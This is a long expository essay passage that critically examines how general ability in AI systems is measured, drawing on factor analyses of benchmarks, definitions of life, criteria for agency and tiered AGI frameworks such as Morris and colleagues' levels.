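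Factor analysis starts from a table of correlations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and a negative number means one tends to fall as the other rises. Here is an invented example with four tests.

| | Vocabulary | Reading | Arithmetic | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
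| Arithmetic | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Geometry | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

The analyst looks for the weighted average of the tests that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. In this case it is the plain average of all four. The table is so regular that anyone can work out its share by adding up a row (1 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.6) and dividing by the number of tests, which gives 65%. The next best summary is a person's language scores minus their mathematics scores, and it accounts for another 25%. (Strictly, this is principal component analysis, the method Krakauer uses. Factor analysis proper also sets aside the part of each score that is peculiar to one test.)

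Now suppose that every correlation between different tests were 0.6, so that language and mathematics no longer formed separate groups. The average would then account for 70%, only slightly more than the 65% in the first table, although the first table contains two distinguishable abilities and the second contains only one. A large first factor is therefore not enough to show that the tests measure one thing, and the analyst also has to examine the variation that factor leaves unexplained.

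Even a single factor might have more than one cause. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that *g* would appear if each test drew on many small abilities and shared some of them with the other tests. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric *g*, which is a pattern in the scores, from psychological *g*, a capacity that would explain the pattern.

### Evidence for a common factor in AI

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, as the tests. They usually find a large first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 language models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that models rank in similar orders on 17 benchmarks, with a median correlation of 0.73 between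 pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. Epoch AI uses this agreement to justify its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case in *AI Cartography*. They analyzed how more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard for open models answered individual questions on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures, from six unrelated abilities to a single general one, and chose a structure with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor persisted when they repeated the analysis with different samples of questions. It also rose with model size, and this relationship stayed stable after they controlled for who had submitted each model and how it had been tuned.

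The same analysis shows that the general factor is not the only one. The separate factor for following instructions depended on how developers had tuned a model and hardly at all on its size. Some tuning was associated with better instruction-following and, less reliably, with worse results on a benchmark of "soft reasoning".

Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models again by the general factor alone. Only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% remained in the top 1%, but about 90% of those in the top 10% stayed there. This is fairly encouraging for frameworks with a few broad levels, but discouraging for attempts to tell which of two leading models is more capable.

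### Evidence against it

Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which makes benchmark scores correlate more strongly than they do among current models. Krakauer tried to remove this effect in a study of published scores for 39 models, from February 2019 to December 2025, on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science.

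| Models | Benchmarks | Number of models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 5 | 19 | 90% |
| The same, with the trend over time removed | 5 | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 5 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 5 | 7 | 77% |
| September 2024 onward | 4 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets these figures as the rise and fall of a general factor. While every company was building larger versions of the same design, models improved at everything together. They then began to diverge as companies added step-by-step reasoning, tools and specialized training.

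The decline may be real, but the evidence for it is thin. The 64% figure comes from four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for a significance test. The drop from 92% to 77% compares two groups of seven. Scores on several benchmarks were also close to the maximum by the end, and that alone can lower correlations. When Krakauer compared the results with randomly shuffled data, all seven analyses that had enough models showed a significant first component and no significant second one.

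Krakauer also subtracts the first component from the scores, reports that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and presents this as a sign of trade-offs between abilities. However, the first component gives all five benchmarks almost equal weight, so the five leftover scores for each model must nearly cancel out. If those scores also vary by similar amounts, their average correlation will be about −0.25 whatever the models are like. Individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlate at +0.59, while school arithmetic and graduate-level science correlate at −0.80. There may be a division between hard reasoning and routine execution, within the small part of the variation that the first component leaves unexplained.

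Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, raises a different objection, that the general factor may largely be a stand-in for model size. Kearns analyzed 4,395 models from the same leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues used, on 19 kinds of task, including detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. A standard analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation. When Kearns included model size and rescaled the scores so that a gain near the top or bottom of the range counted for more than the same gain in the middle, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

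Kearns concludes that size created the illusion of a general factor. But the thesis also reports that when the scores are rescaled and size is left out, the shares are almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the rescaling, not size, split the factor. This is still a serious problem for a single scale, because the number of factors can depend on how benchmark scores are spaced. Nobody knows the correct spacing, just as nobody at first knew whether mercury or alcohol expanded evenly.

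The factor could still be real even though it is linked to size, because size might be a common cause that improves many abilities at once. When Kearns predicted models' scores on a task from their results on the other 18, the predictions were also much better than those based on size alone, so size isn't the full explanation.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives some evidence of a second dimension. Besides one large component, it describes a smaller one of borderline significance. Models that score high on the smaller component are good at agentic tasks, which involve carrying out a series of actions, but worse at vision and apparently at mathematics. If this holds up, a general score will tend to underrate some systems on agentic tasks, the kind of work that makes people worry about autonomy.

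On balance, there is a good case for a strong common factor among the models studied so far, but not for measuring only that factor. The benchmarks are also less independent of one another than Regnault's instruments were. Models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and companies work to improve their models' scores on well-known benchmarks, so some of the agreement between benchmarks could come from faults they share.

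### Is there a notion of AGI that fits every set of tasks?

Factor analysis describes only the tests chosen for it. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this dependence on the choice of tests is unavoidable, and that calling a system "AGI" has no definite meaning without naming a set of tasks.

Majumdar defines AGI as a relation between a system and four other things: a family of tasks, a distribution that gives the probability of each task, a way to score performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power and time. The system must satisfy nine axioms. The breadth axiom is

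P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where θ is the passing score and δ is the share of tasks the system may fail. If δ is 0.1, the system must pass at least 90% of tasks drawn from the distribution. The other axioms concern learning within a task, transfer between tasks, combining tasks, robustness, autonomy, tool use, well-calibrated confidence and respect for constraints.

The central theorem is that a system can be AGI under one distribution and not under another. To prove it, Majumdar takes a task the system does well and a task it does badly, and imagines two distributions, each containing only one of those tasks. The theorem is hard to dispute but weak, since nobody would call a distribution with a single task general. A related theorem covers guarantees for every possible distribution. A system's lowest possible average score is its score on its worst task, so it would have to pass every task in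 the family to meet such a guarantee.

Majumdar also claims that an "arbitrarily small" change in the distribution can destroy a system's status as AGI. The proof mixes in a task that the system fails, and it works only if the added share is larger than δ. If δ is 0.1, a system that passes every task keeps its status until failed tasks make up more than a tenth of the mixture. As with any pass mark, a small change is enough only for a system already near the threshold. If a system passes 91% of tasks, adding slightly more than 1% of failed ones will bring it below the 90% threshold.

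Some of the other results are shakier. The proof of a theorem about robustness counts any chance of a worse result as a violation, but the axiom permits some failures, so the proof holds only when the number permitted is zero. A theorem about transfer puts an upper limit on the expected gap between a system's scores on its practice tasks and on new ones. The limit is lowest when the system retains little information about the practice tasks, which makes practice scores a better guide to new tasks, but the paper concludes the opposite.

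Majumdar's most ambitious theorem is that no computer program can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is AGI. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs can determine about the behavior of other programs. But Rice's theorem applies to programs in general, including ones that may run forever, while Majumdar's systems have limited resources. With a finite list of tasks and a strict time limit, a checker could in principle run the system on each task and check the results. The paper doesn't show that Rice's theorem applies to these limited systems. Even if the theorem did apply, it would rule out only a method that works for every possible system, and evaluators could still test a particular one.

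Anyone who calls a system general should still say for which tasks, at what standard and with what resources. But that doesn't make every ranking arbitrary. If one system beats another on every task, it has the higher average under every distribution of tasks. The choice of distribution matters only when each system is better at something. So the more closely the benchmarks' rankings correlate, the less an overall ranking depends on how someone weights the benchmarks.

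### Where the comparison with life breaks down

AI researchers can test whether general ability is one thing much more directly than biologists can test whether life is. Biologists have one example of life and can't rerun its history, while AI researchers have thousands of systems and can make more. A developer can train two models that differ only in size, or only in their training data, and see which abilities change together. Most of the evidence above comes instead from comparing models that already existed, and Kearns warns that such data can't establish what causes what.

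Hardy and colleagues point out that many AI leaderboard entries are also modified, merged or compressed versions of a small number of base models. Four thousand entries therefore amount to far fewer than 4,000 independent examples, and some of what they have in common may be inherited, as it may be in living things.

The other big difference is that people design AI systems, whereas bacteria didn't evolve to satisfy a biologist's checklist. A company can train a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or build one that is excellent at coding and poor at everything else. If enough companies did the latter, the common factor would weaken, even if the earlier measurements were correct. The factor describes the systems people have chosen to build so far, and those choices can change within months. The newest models in Krakauer's analysis date from December 2025. A framework that relies on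 a common factor needs a fresh analysis whenever the leading systems change, using tests on which those systems still score differently.

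## Choosing criteria and testing them on hard cases

After deciding what a framework should grade, its designers need criteria, which are conditions for belonging to a category or reaching a level. People usually build a list of criteria from clear examples. Someone defining life might notice that cats, oaks and mushrooms all use energy. A candle flame uses energy too, so they add reproduction to exclude it. But a flame can spread from one candle to another, so it still meets the criteria, while mules no longer do because they are sterile.

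### Five cases for four definitions

The table applies the four main families of definitions of life to five cases. The metabolic definition requires a thing to build and maintain itself with energy and materials from outside, and the thermodynamic one requires it to stay ordered by taking in energy. The Darwinian column uses Joyce's wording, and the checklist column uses the textbook list, from energy use to adapting to the environment. The marks are inferences from these wordings.

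| Case | Usual verdict | Metabolic | Thermodynamic | Darwinian | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Alive | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass (disputed) |
| Mule | Alive | Pass | Pass | Fail (disputed) | Fail (disputed) |
| Virus | No agreement | Fail | Fail (disputed) | Pass (disputed) | Fail |
| Fire | Not alive | Pass (disputed) | Pass (disputed) | Fail | Fail |
| Crystal | Not alive | Fail | Fail (disputed) | Fail | Fail |

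Fire passes the metabolic definition because a flame takes in fuel, releases energy and, as Maynard Smith pointed out, keeps its form. A defender can fairly reply that burning only breaks fuel down and builds nothing, but then "metabolism" must mean something narrower than using energy, and the definition should say what.

Cleland and Chyba note that crystals are the standard problem for thermodynamic definitions of life. A crystal is highly ordered, so it meets any definition that requires only order, as does a virus particle outside a cell. Neither meets a definition that also requires a constant supply of energy, since both stay as they are without one. Fire does need a constant supply, because it goes out without fuel, so whether it meets the stricter definition depends on whether a flame's steady shape counts as order.

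NASA's Darwinian definition of life is hard to apply to mules and viruses. Joyce applied "capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution" to populations rather than individuals, but mules don't form a breeding population. Viruses do evolve, but they copy themselves only inside a host cell, so people disagree about whether they are "self-sustained". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the definition might therefore include viruses and exclude mules, the opposite of what most biology textbooks teach.

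A mule also fails the checklist if every item is required. Attempts to define life by reproduction go back at least to Aristotle, according to an article from the University of Colorado Boulder, and the mule is a counterexample to all of them. Even a bacterium may not meet every item. Abbott and Persson observe that many textbook lists mix criteria for individuals with criteria for populations. A single bacterium can grow but can't evolve, while a population can evolve but doesn't develop from embryo to adult. So nothing meets the whole list if "adapt" means adapt by evolution.

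### How definitions fail

As the table shows, the metabolic definition is too broad because it includes fire, and the Darwinian definition is too narrow because it excludes mules. Abbott and Persson call NASA's definition both too broad, because almost anything is a chemical system, and too narrow, because an artificial cell is unlikely to have evolved. Neither charge is quite fair, because a thing has to meet all the conditions, not just the chemical one, and "capable" means that it need not have evolved already.

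A definition can also fail when someone defends it against a counterexample. A defender of the metabolic definition might dismiss fire as an unimportant exception. Cleland and Chyba reply that this adds an unstated criterion. The defender needs a way to tell important exceptions from unimportant ones, and it can't be metabolism, because fire meets that criterion. The definition should include whatever criterion the defender is using, so that other people can check it.

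Some defenders of the Darwinian definition try to save it by distinguishing "life", the evolving system, from "living entities", such as a mule, that the system produces. Cleland and Chyba say this distinction needs to be more than an ad hoc way to protect a particular definition. It may meet that standard, because it also helps with a separate problem. Abbott and Persson draw a similar line because metabolism helps to tell a living individual from a dead one, whereas evolution has little to do with whether an individual is alive.

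### Asking many experts

If no list works, one could collect many experts' definitions and look for what they share. In *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) asked researchers in biology, physics, computer science and other fields to define life in about three sentences, and analyzed 68 answers. One respondent called life "information that can replicate itself". Another wrote, in effect, that something is alive if systems that consider themselves alive consider it alive.

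Three language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, rated how well each pair of definitions agreed, from −1 for incompatible to 1 for fully aligned. Each model rated each pair six times, three times in each order, and the researchers averaged the 18 ratings for each pair. A clustering program then started with each definition in its own group and repeatedly merged the most similar groups. The researchers stopped it at eight groups, where further merging would have combined clearly different ideas.

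Two groups contain 45 of the 68 definitions. The larger, with 24, describes life as a self-maintaining, goal-directed system that processes information. The other, with 21, emphasizes self-organization and the flow of energy. One of the smallest groups has two definitions, in which the boundary between living and nonliving comes from the observer. Bender and colleagues conclude that the definitions form a continuous landscape, and that people should stop treating the definition of life as a yes-or-no sorting problem.

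The models' ratings were fairly consistent, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.81 between models, but their groupings were much less so. Working separately, the models produced between seven and eleven groups, and all three agreed on whether two definitions belonged together for only 54% of pairs. Three random groupings with the same group sizes as the final eight would agree on about 46% of pairs by chance, though this comparison is rough because the separate models' groups may have had different sizes. These results give little reason to attach much importance to the exact boundaries between groups.

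Bender and colleagues chose the respondents by hand, included two of themselves, and don't claim that the sample represents any field. Even a larger sample would only measure opinions. They place viruses between the two groups that define life by self-replication, and suggest that current language models might belong between one of those and the largest group. These placements are guesses, because the study used language models only to compare definitions with each other, and nobody applied the definitions to a virus or a language model.

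A continuous range of opinion about life doesn't show that life is a matter of degree. A seventeenth-century survey about water might have found a smooth range of views, from people who stressed its wetness to people who stressed its power to dissolve things, and none of them would have mentioned hydrogen. A map of opinions can show which criteria experts consider and which rival definitions are nearly the same. People designing a framework could use one to find candidate criteria, but they would still have to test those criteria on actual cases.

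### Defining life from examples

Abbott and Persson start from things instead of opinions, using the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance. Wittgenstein observed that games have no obvious set of features common to all of them and found in nothing else. Solitaire has only one player, but people recognize it as a game because it resembles other card games. A definition of this kind requires enough overall similarity to known members, but no single feature.

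Abbott and Persson took about 30 criteria from textbooks and research papers and applied them to 32 things. Seventeen were clearly living, such as mice and yeast, and they classed eight as nonliving, such as snowflakes and prions. The other seven were ambiguous, including viruses, sperm and red blood cells. They marked whether each thing met each criterion, then ran the analysis twice, counting the ambiguous cases first as living and then as nonliving.

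Grouping the 32 things by overall similarity mostly separated the living from the nonliving. Sperm and red blood cells ended up near parasitic bacteria, and viruses with the nonliving things. The margin was small, since sperm and red blood cells met 14 or 15 criteria and viruses met 12 or 13.

Which criteria worked best depended on how Abbott and Persson classified the ambiguous cases. When they counted those cases as nonliving, feeding and homeostasis (keeping a steady internal state) each sorted all 32 things correctly. When they counted them as living, no criterion sorted everything correctly, and the best ones included having genes and having chromosomes. Natural selection, which is central to the NASA definition, did not help in that case.

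When ambiguous cases were counted as living, a statistical method that combined the criteria classified only 14 of the 32 things correctly. Abbott and Persson take this as a sign that more information won't necessarily settle what is alive. But calling everything living would have got 24 right. The method used more than twenty criteria and had only 32 examples to learn from, so its poor score may be due more to the method than to any difficulty in defining life.

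Abbott and Persson call their results preliminary, and they deliberately chose awkward cases. Still, the dependence on seven disputed verdicts is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to extract a definition from examples, because statistics can find criteria that match a set of verdicts, but people have to supply the verdicts. Some of the marks also required judgment. For instance, a mature red blood cell contains no genes, but genes controlled its development. Abbott and Persson marked the criteria and verdicts separately, so a critic can at least see which judgments to challenge.

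### Stretching the criteria to cover software

Alavi, Akhoundi and Kouchmeshki (2025), in *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness*, look for a software counterpart to each term in existing definitions of life. In NASA's definition, they drop the word "chemical" and reinterpret "self-sustaining" as managing computing resources and correcting errors, and "Darwinian evolution" as repeated improvement, for example by evolutionary algorithms. The second column below shows how they reinterpret Koshland's seven pillars. The third column, which is not from the paper, tests the same readings on an ordinary phone.

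| Pillar | Alavi and colleagues' reading for AI | What a phone has |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Network architecture and training code | An operating system |
| Improvisation | Learning during use | A keyboard that learns its owner's vocabulary |
| Compartmentalization | Modules that run separately | Apps that can't read each other's files |
| Energy | Computing resources | A processor and a battery |
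| Regeneration | Retraining and removing corrupted data | Restoring damaged files from a backup |
| Adaptability | Adjusting to new conditions | Dimming the screen in the dark |
| Seclusion | Access controls and security | A passcode |

The phone passes all seven. Alavi and colleagues offer a formula, which they call illustrative, that is even easier to pass. It counts a system as "life-like" if it satisfies any one of three adapted definitions, and it makes energy optional in Koshland's list.

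They anticipate the objection that their criteria would admit simple machines. A car doesn't count, they argue, because it doesn't modify itself in response to its surroundings or repair wear without human help. But AI systems also depend on people, who supply the electricity, replace broken chips and usually decide when to retrain. They apply "self-maintenance" strictly to the car and loosely to the AI system. If they applied either standard to both, they would have to treat the two much more alike.

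Schmidhuber (2007) is more consistent in *2006*, an essay on the history of AI. He remarks that cars are alive according to most definitions from artificial life research, because they multiply and evolve. They need mines, factories and workers to do so, but animals also need a complicated environment to reproduce. Organisms carry their building instructions in their DNA, and Schmidhuber imagines a car that carries its own in a manual in the glove compartment. Anyone who finds it absurd to call cars alive has to name the difference that matters and apply it to software too.

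Alavi and colleagues do have a reasonable motive. Requiring life to be "chemical" excludes all software before anyone has examined any of it, and a definition based on familiar organisms might accidentally exclude unfamiliar life. Widening a term is sometimes right. For example, molecular theory gave chemists a reason to count ice as water that was independent of any wish to include it.

We learn nothing about a system by loosening each term of a definition until the system passes. If "energy" can mean electricity, computing power or nothing at all, the system was certain to pass before anyone examined it. A pass is informative only if the terms had fixed meanings beforehand and the system could have failed.

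### Four cases for agency

The word "agent" is used at least as loosely. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed (2025)* quotes Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who remarked in 1995 that being asked what an agent is embarrasses their field just as being asked what intelligence is embarrasses AI researchers. The paper adds that product descriptions often leave it unclear whether a system that simply answers prompts counts as an agent.

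Lassiter and Bent organize their 2026 compendium of agent criteria, metrics and benchmarks around five dimensions. Environmental interaction means perceiving, understanding and manipulating an environment. Learning and adaptation means improving performance and changing behavior. Autonomy means operating without outside guidance. Goal-directed behavior means forming, understanding and achieving objectives. Temporal coherence means staying consistent across memory, context and intent.

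The sources don't apply these criteria to the four cases below, so the marks are inferences. The thermostat is a plain wall model that turns the heating on and off. The chess program searches ahead and stores the position between moves, but doesn't learn from its games. The chat model only writes text and keeps nothing after a conversation ends. The last case is the same chat model with access to a browser, email and files, and permission to take many steps on one instruction.

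| Case | Environmental interaction | Learning and adaptation | Autonomy | Goal-directed behavior | Temporal coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Pass (disputed) | Fail | Pass | Fail (disputed) | Fail |
| Chess program | Pass (disputed) | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Chat model | Fail (disputed) | Fail (disputed) | Fail | Pass (disputed) | Pass (disputed) |
| Same model with tools | Pass | Pass (disputed) | Pass | Pass | Pass |

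The thermostat senses and changes the room's temperature, but it probably doesn't understand anything. The chess program changes only the position on a board. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) allows abstract environments, such as a space of mathematical theorems, so a chessboard should count. But then a conversation is arguably an environment too, and the chat model changes it with every reply. Bent still excludes basic chatbots for having no meaningful effect on their environment.

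Whether the model learns is disputed because measures in the compendium would produce different results. One of them, the "adaptability delta", measures how much better a system performs after seeing a few examples. A chat model can do well on it even though nothing it learns outlasts the conversation. Bent's lowest level of learning instead involves updating the system's parameters, which neither version of the model does during use. There is a stronger case that the version with tools learns, because it can save notes and read them later.

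Goals cause a similar problem. Lassiter and Bent reproduce a five-level scale of goal complexity whose lowest level is pursuing one goal in a fairly direct way, which a thermostat arguably does. A scale of "purpose" in the same compendium puts purely reactive behavior, such as a thermostat's, at zero, its lowest level. The chat model can keep to a lesson plan through a long tutoring session, but it would fail a definition that required it to pursue the goal after the student left. Its temporal coherence is disputed for the same reason.

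The thermostat meets the criterion for autonomy because it runs all winter unattended, while the chat model fails because it waits for a message before each reply. This result is odd only if more capable systems are supposed to be more autonomous. Lassiter and Bent report Feng and colleagues' view that designers can set a system's autonomy independently of its capabilities.

Bent also sets three minimum requirements for calling a system an agent: a measurable effect on the environment, goal-directed behavior and awareness of the environment's state. A robot vacuum cleaner qualifies, and a language model with tools is an edge case that depends on the implementation. Bent excludes older expert systems, which apply fixed rules, partly because they don't learn. But learning isn't one of the three requirements, and Bent describes the vacuum cleaner as unable to improve through experience. The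 expert systems may well fail for another reason Bent gives, which is that they don't interact with an environment. Even so, Bent uses learning as an unstated criterion, of the kind Cleland and Chyba warned about, and applies it to the expert systems but not to the vacuum cleaner.

### A procedure for testing criteria

People designing a framework can guard against these failures by choosing the test cases before the criteria. They should include clear members, clear nonmembers and some awkward cases, and describe each one precisely. "A chatbot" is too vague, because a chatbot with memory and access to email may need to be classified differently from one without them.

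Next they should write down the verdict each case should get, and why. Machery complained that researchers took their verdicts about life from common sense, but the verdicts for a framework with a definite purpose can come from that purpose. Suppose a company has to decide which systems need a person who can stop them in the middle of a task. The thermostat doesn't, since it can only turn the heating on or off, and neither does the chess program, since the worst it can do is lose a game. The chat model doesn't either, provided its user reads each reply before acting on it, though it may need other safeguards. The model with tools does, because it could delete files or send emails before anyone noticed.

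They should test criteria only after that. Autonomy alone is too broad, because the thermostat and the chess program both qualify. A better criterion might be "can act outside its own program, before a person reviews the action, in ways its designers did not list in advance". Of the four cases, only the model with tools meets it.

Criteria that fit the cases their authors had in mind may still fail on new ones, so it helps to hold some cases back for testing. One could be an automated trading program, which Bent uses as an example of limited autonomy. Its designers listed its actions (buying and selling) in advance, so the candidate criterion excludes it. Yet it could lose a fortune in seconds, and the company would want someone able to stop it. Replacing "in ways its designers did not list in advance" with "in ways that are costly or hard to undo" includes the trading program and still excludes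 the chess program. The authors should then test the new wording on further cases, interpreting "costly" the same way each time.

When there is no agreed verdict on a case, those choosing criteria can follow Abbott and Persson and run the test twice, first counting the case as an instance and then not counting it. If the two runs favor different criteria, someone has to decide openly whether the case counts.

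A verdict on a test case can also turn out to be wrong. Cleland and Chyba mention a seventeenth-century debate over whether bats are birds. Bats looked more like birds than like rodents until people understood the anatomy and physiology of both. Someone who had fixed "bats are birds" as a test case would have been right to change it later, given the new evidence. Framework designers can change their verdicts too, but they should record the reason, which can't simply be that their favorite criterion gives a different answer.

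## Combining criteria into one level or a profile

When a framework has several criteria, some systems will do well on one and badly on another. The framework's designers can combine the results into a single level, which is easy to remember and to write into a rule, or publish a profile that reports each result separately. Schools face the same choice when they decide whether to average a pupil's marks across subjects. Biologists also face it when they try to measure how alive a virus is instead of classifying it as alive or not.

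### Degrees of lifeness

Malaterre and Chartier's *Beyond categorical definitions of life* proposes replacing the question "Is it alive?" with "What is its lifeness?", where lifeness comes in degrees and has several dimensions.

An earlier scheme for grading life, by the philosopher Mark Bedau, starts from three functions (a container, a metabolism and a program) and ranks chemical systems by the number of interactions within and between those functions, up to nine. Malaterre and Chartier object that this count ignores how well a system performs each function. It also gives the same score, one, to a system with a single function that regulates itself and a system with two functions, one of which affects the other.

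Malaterre and Chartier looked to what biologists write to choose the dimensions, rather than choosing them by intuition. They collected 30,622 articles from 54 journals, most published between 2007 and 2012, and applied topic modeling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They measured how strongly each pair of words tended to share a paragraph, and a program then sorted the 12,671 different words into 200 groups, or topics. Malaterre and Chartier read the leading words of each topic and gave it a label, such as "fermentation" or "gene sequences".

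They sorted the topics by hand into eleven categories and set aside the three on applications, experiments and research methods. The other eight became the dimensions of lifeness: metabolism, catalysis, cell structure, genetics, evolvability, and interactions with the environment, with plants and animals, and with humans.

Finally, they measured how closely each dimension was associated with the words for seven things: bacteria, archaea (single-celled organisms that look much like bacteria), viruses, phages (viruses that infect bacteria), plasmids (small rings of DNA), prions (infectious proteins) and adenine (a component of DNA). They set the score for bacteria at 1. This gave each of the seven a profile, or "lifeness signature". Viruses scored below bacteria on six dimensions, most clearly on metabolism, catalysis and interactions with the environment, but above bacteria on interactions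 with humans and with plants and animals.

*Is Life Binary or Gradual?* (Malaterre, 2024) gives an example of two things that differ without either being more alive. A giant virus can store a vast amount of genetic information but can't make everything it needs to copy itself. Some bacteria that live inside other cells store less information but make a fairly large share of their own components. To call one of them more alive, someone has to decide how to weigh genetic information against metabolism, and the facts about the virus and the bacterium don't determine that weighting.

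Malaterre finds it easier to compare such things one activity at a time. One activity is staying separate from the surroundings. A pore in a rock does this crudely, a fragile bubble of fatty acids does it somewhat better, and a modern cell membrane, which controls what passes in and out, does it best.

Even so, Malaterre allows the scores to be averaged, and Malaterre and Chartier combined theirs into a single score. They treated the eight scores as coordinates, measured how far each thing was from bacteria, and rescaled the distances so that bacteria scored 1 and adenine 0. Viruses and archaea both scored roughly halfway between the two, although biologists don't doubt that archaea are alive.

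Unlike the profiles, this merged score counts distance from bacteria in both directions, so a virus that outscores bacteria at interacting with humans is rated less alive for it. The score also fits poorly with Malaterre and Chartier's definition, in which a thing is alive to the extent that it performs well on all the dimensions.

The profiles have their own weaknesses because they measure which words biologists use together. Adenine gets some credit for metabolism because it takes part in it, though it has no metabolism of its own. Malaterre and Chartier assume that sophisticated abilities attract more research, but they admit that archaea may score low because fewer people have studied them. Phages score lower overall than viruses even though phages are viruses, so the scores probably also reflect what different groups of researchers like to write about.

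### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from nine existing definitions of AGI and related ideas, including the Turing test and the OpenAI charter. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so the system need not be conscious or think as people do. It should cover both performance and generality. It should require cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks. It should depend on what a system could do even if nobody has deployed it, since laws or public opposition can keep a capable system out of use. The tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life, even if such tasks are harder to score. Finally, the definition should set out stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

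The resulting framework is a table with performance in the rows and generality in the columns. The version below shortens the lists of examples. Its ratings are from 2023, and those for general systems are out of date.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
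| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is the closest match to most earlier definitions of AGI, whereas the OpenAI charter's definition is nearer to "Exceptional AGI".

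The principles can conflict. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, and the principle about potential supports that rating. But they add that it may be only Competent in practice, since most users find it too hard to write the instructions that produce its best pictures. The principle about realistic tests supports this lower rating.

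A general system reaches a level when it meets the threshold on "most" cognitive tasks, so its level depends heavily on what share counts as "most". Morris and colleagues hesitate to fix a percentage. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are also uneven and people still count as generally intelligent.

Suppose a system reaches levels 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 on ten tasks. If "most" means six tasks out of ten, the system is an Expert. If it means eight, the system is Competent, and if it means nine, Emerging. Two people could therefore agree on every test result and still report levels two steps apart.

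One advantage of the rule is that it uses only the order of the levels, so nobody has to say how much better Expert is than Competent. But it ignores the tasks left over. If "most" means eight out of ten, this system could lose all ability on its two weakest tasks and stay Competent. The result also depends on how people divide up the tasks. Someone who splits mathematics into arithmetic, algebra and geometry counts it three times instead of once.

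The leftover tasks can matter a lot. Morris and colleagues warn that a system might be dangerous if it became very good at chemical engineering before it became good at ethical reasoning, and a single level can't show whether that has happened. They recommend that the documentation for leading models describe the mixture of performance levels, which amounts to publishing a profile next to the level.

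### Four dimensions of agency

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) objects that generality comes in degrees, while the table has only two columns for it. A program that plays one board game and a program that plays many both count as "narrow", though the second is broader. The paper's own scale has six levels: no ability, one task, a family of related tasks, several domains, most domains, and every cognitive task that people can do. The objection to the table is fair, but Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, so they could replace the two columns with a finer scale without changing the definition.

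Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI agents from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions, which are autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the power to perceive an environment and change it. Goal complexity runs from pursuing one goal directly, through breaking a goal into subgoals and balancing them, to generating new goals without limit. They rated four systems, including Waymo's self-driving car.

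| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude with tools equals ChatGPT-3.5 on generality and scores higher on every other dimension. It therefore ranks higher under any weighting that gives every dimension some positive weight. Decision theorists call this relation "dominance". Claude with tools and Waymo both dominate AlphaGo as well.

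In the remaining three pairs, neither system dominates. For example, Waymo is ahead of Claude on autonomy and efficacy, equal on goal complexity and behind on generality. This comparison doesn't settle which of them is more of an agent, just as comparing the giant virus with the bacterium doesn't settle which is more alive.

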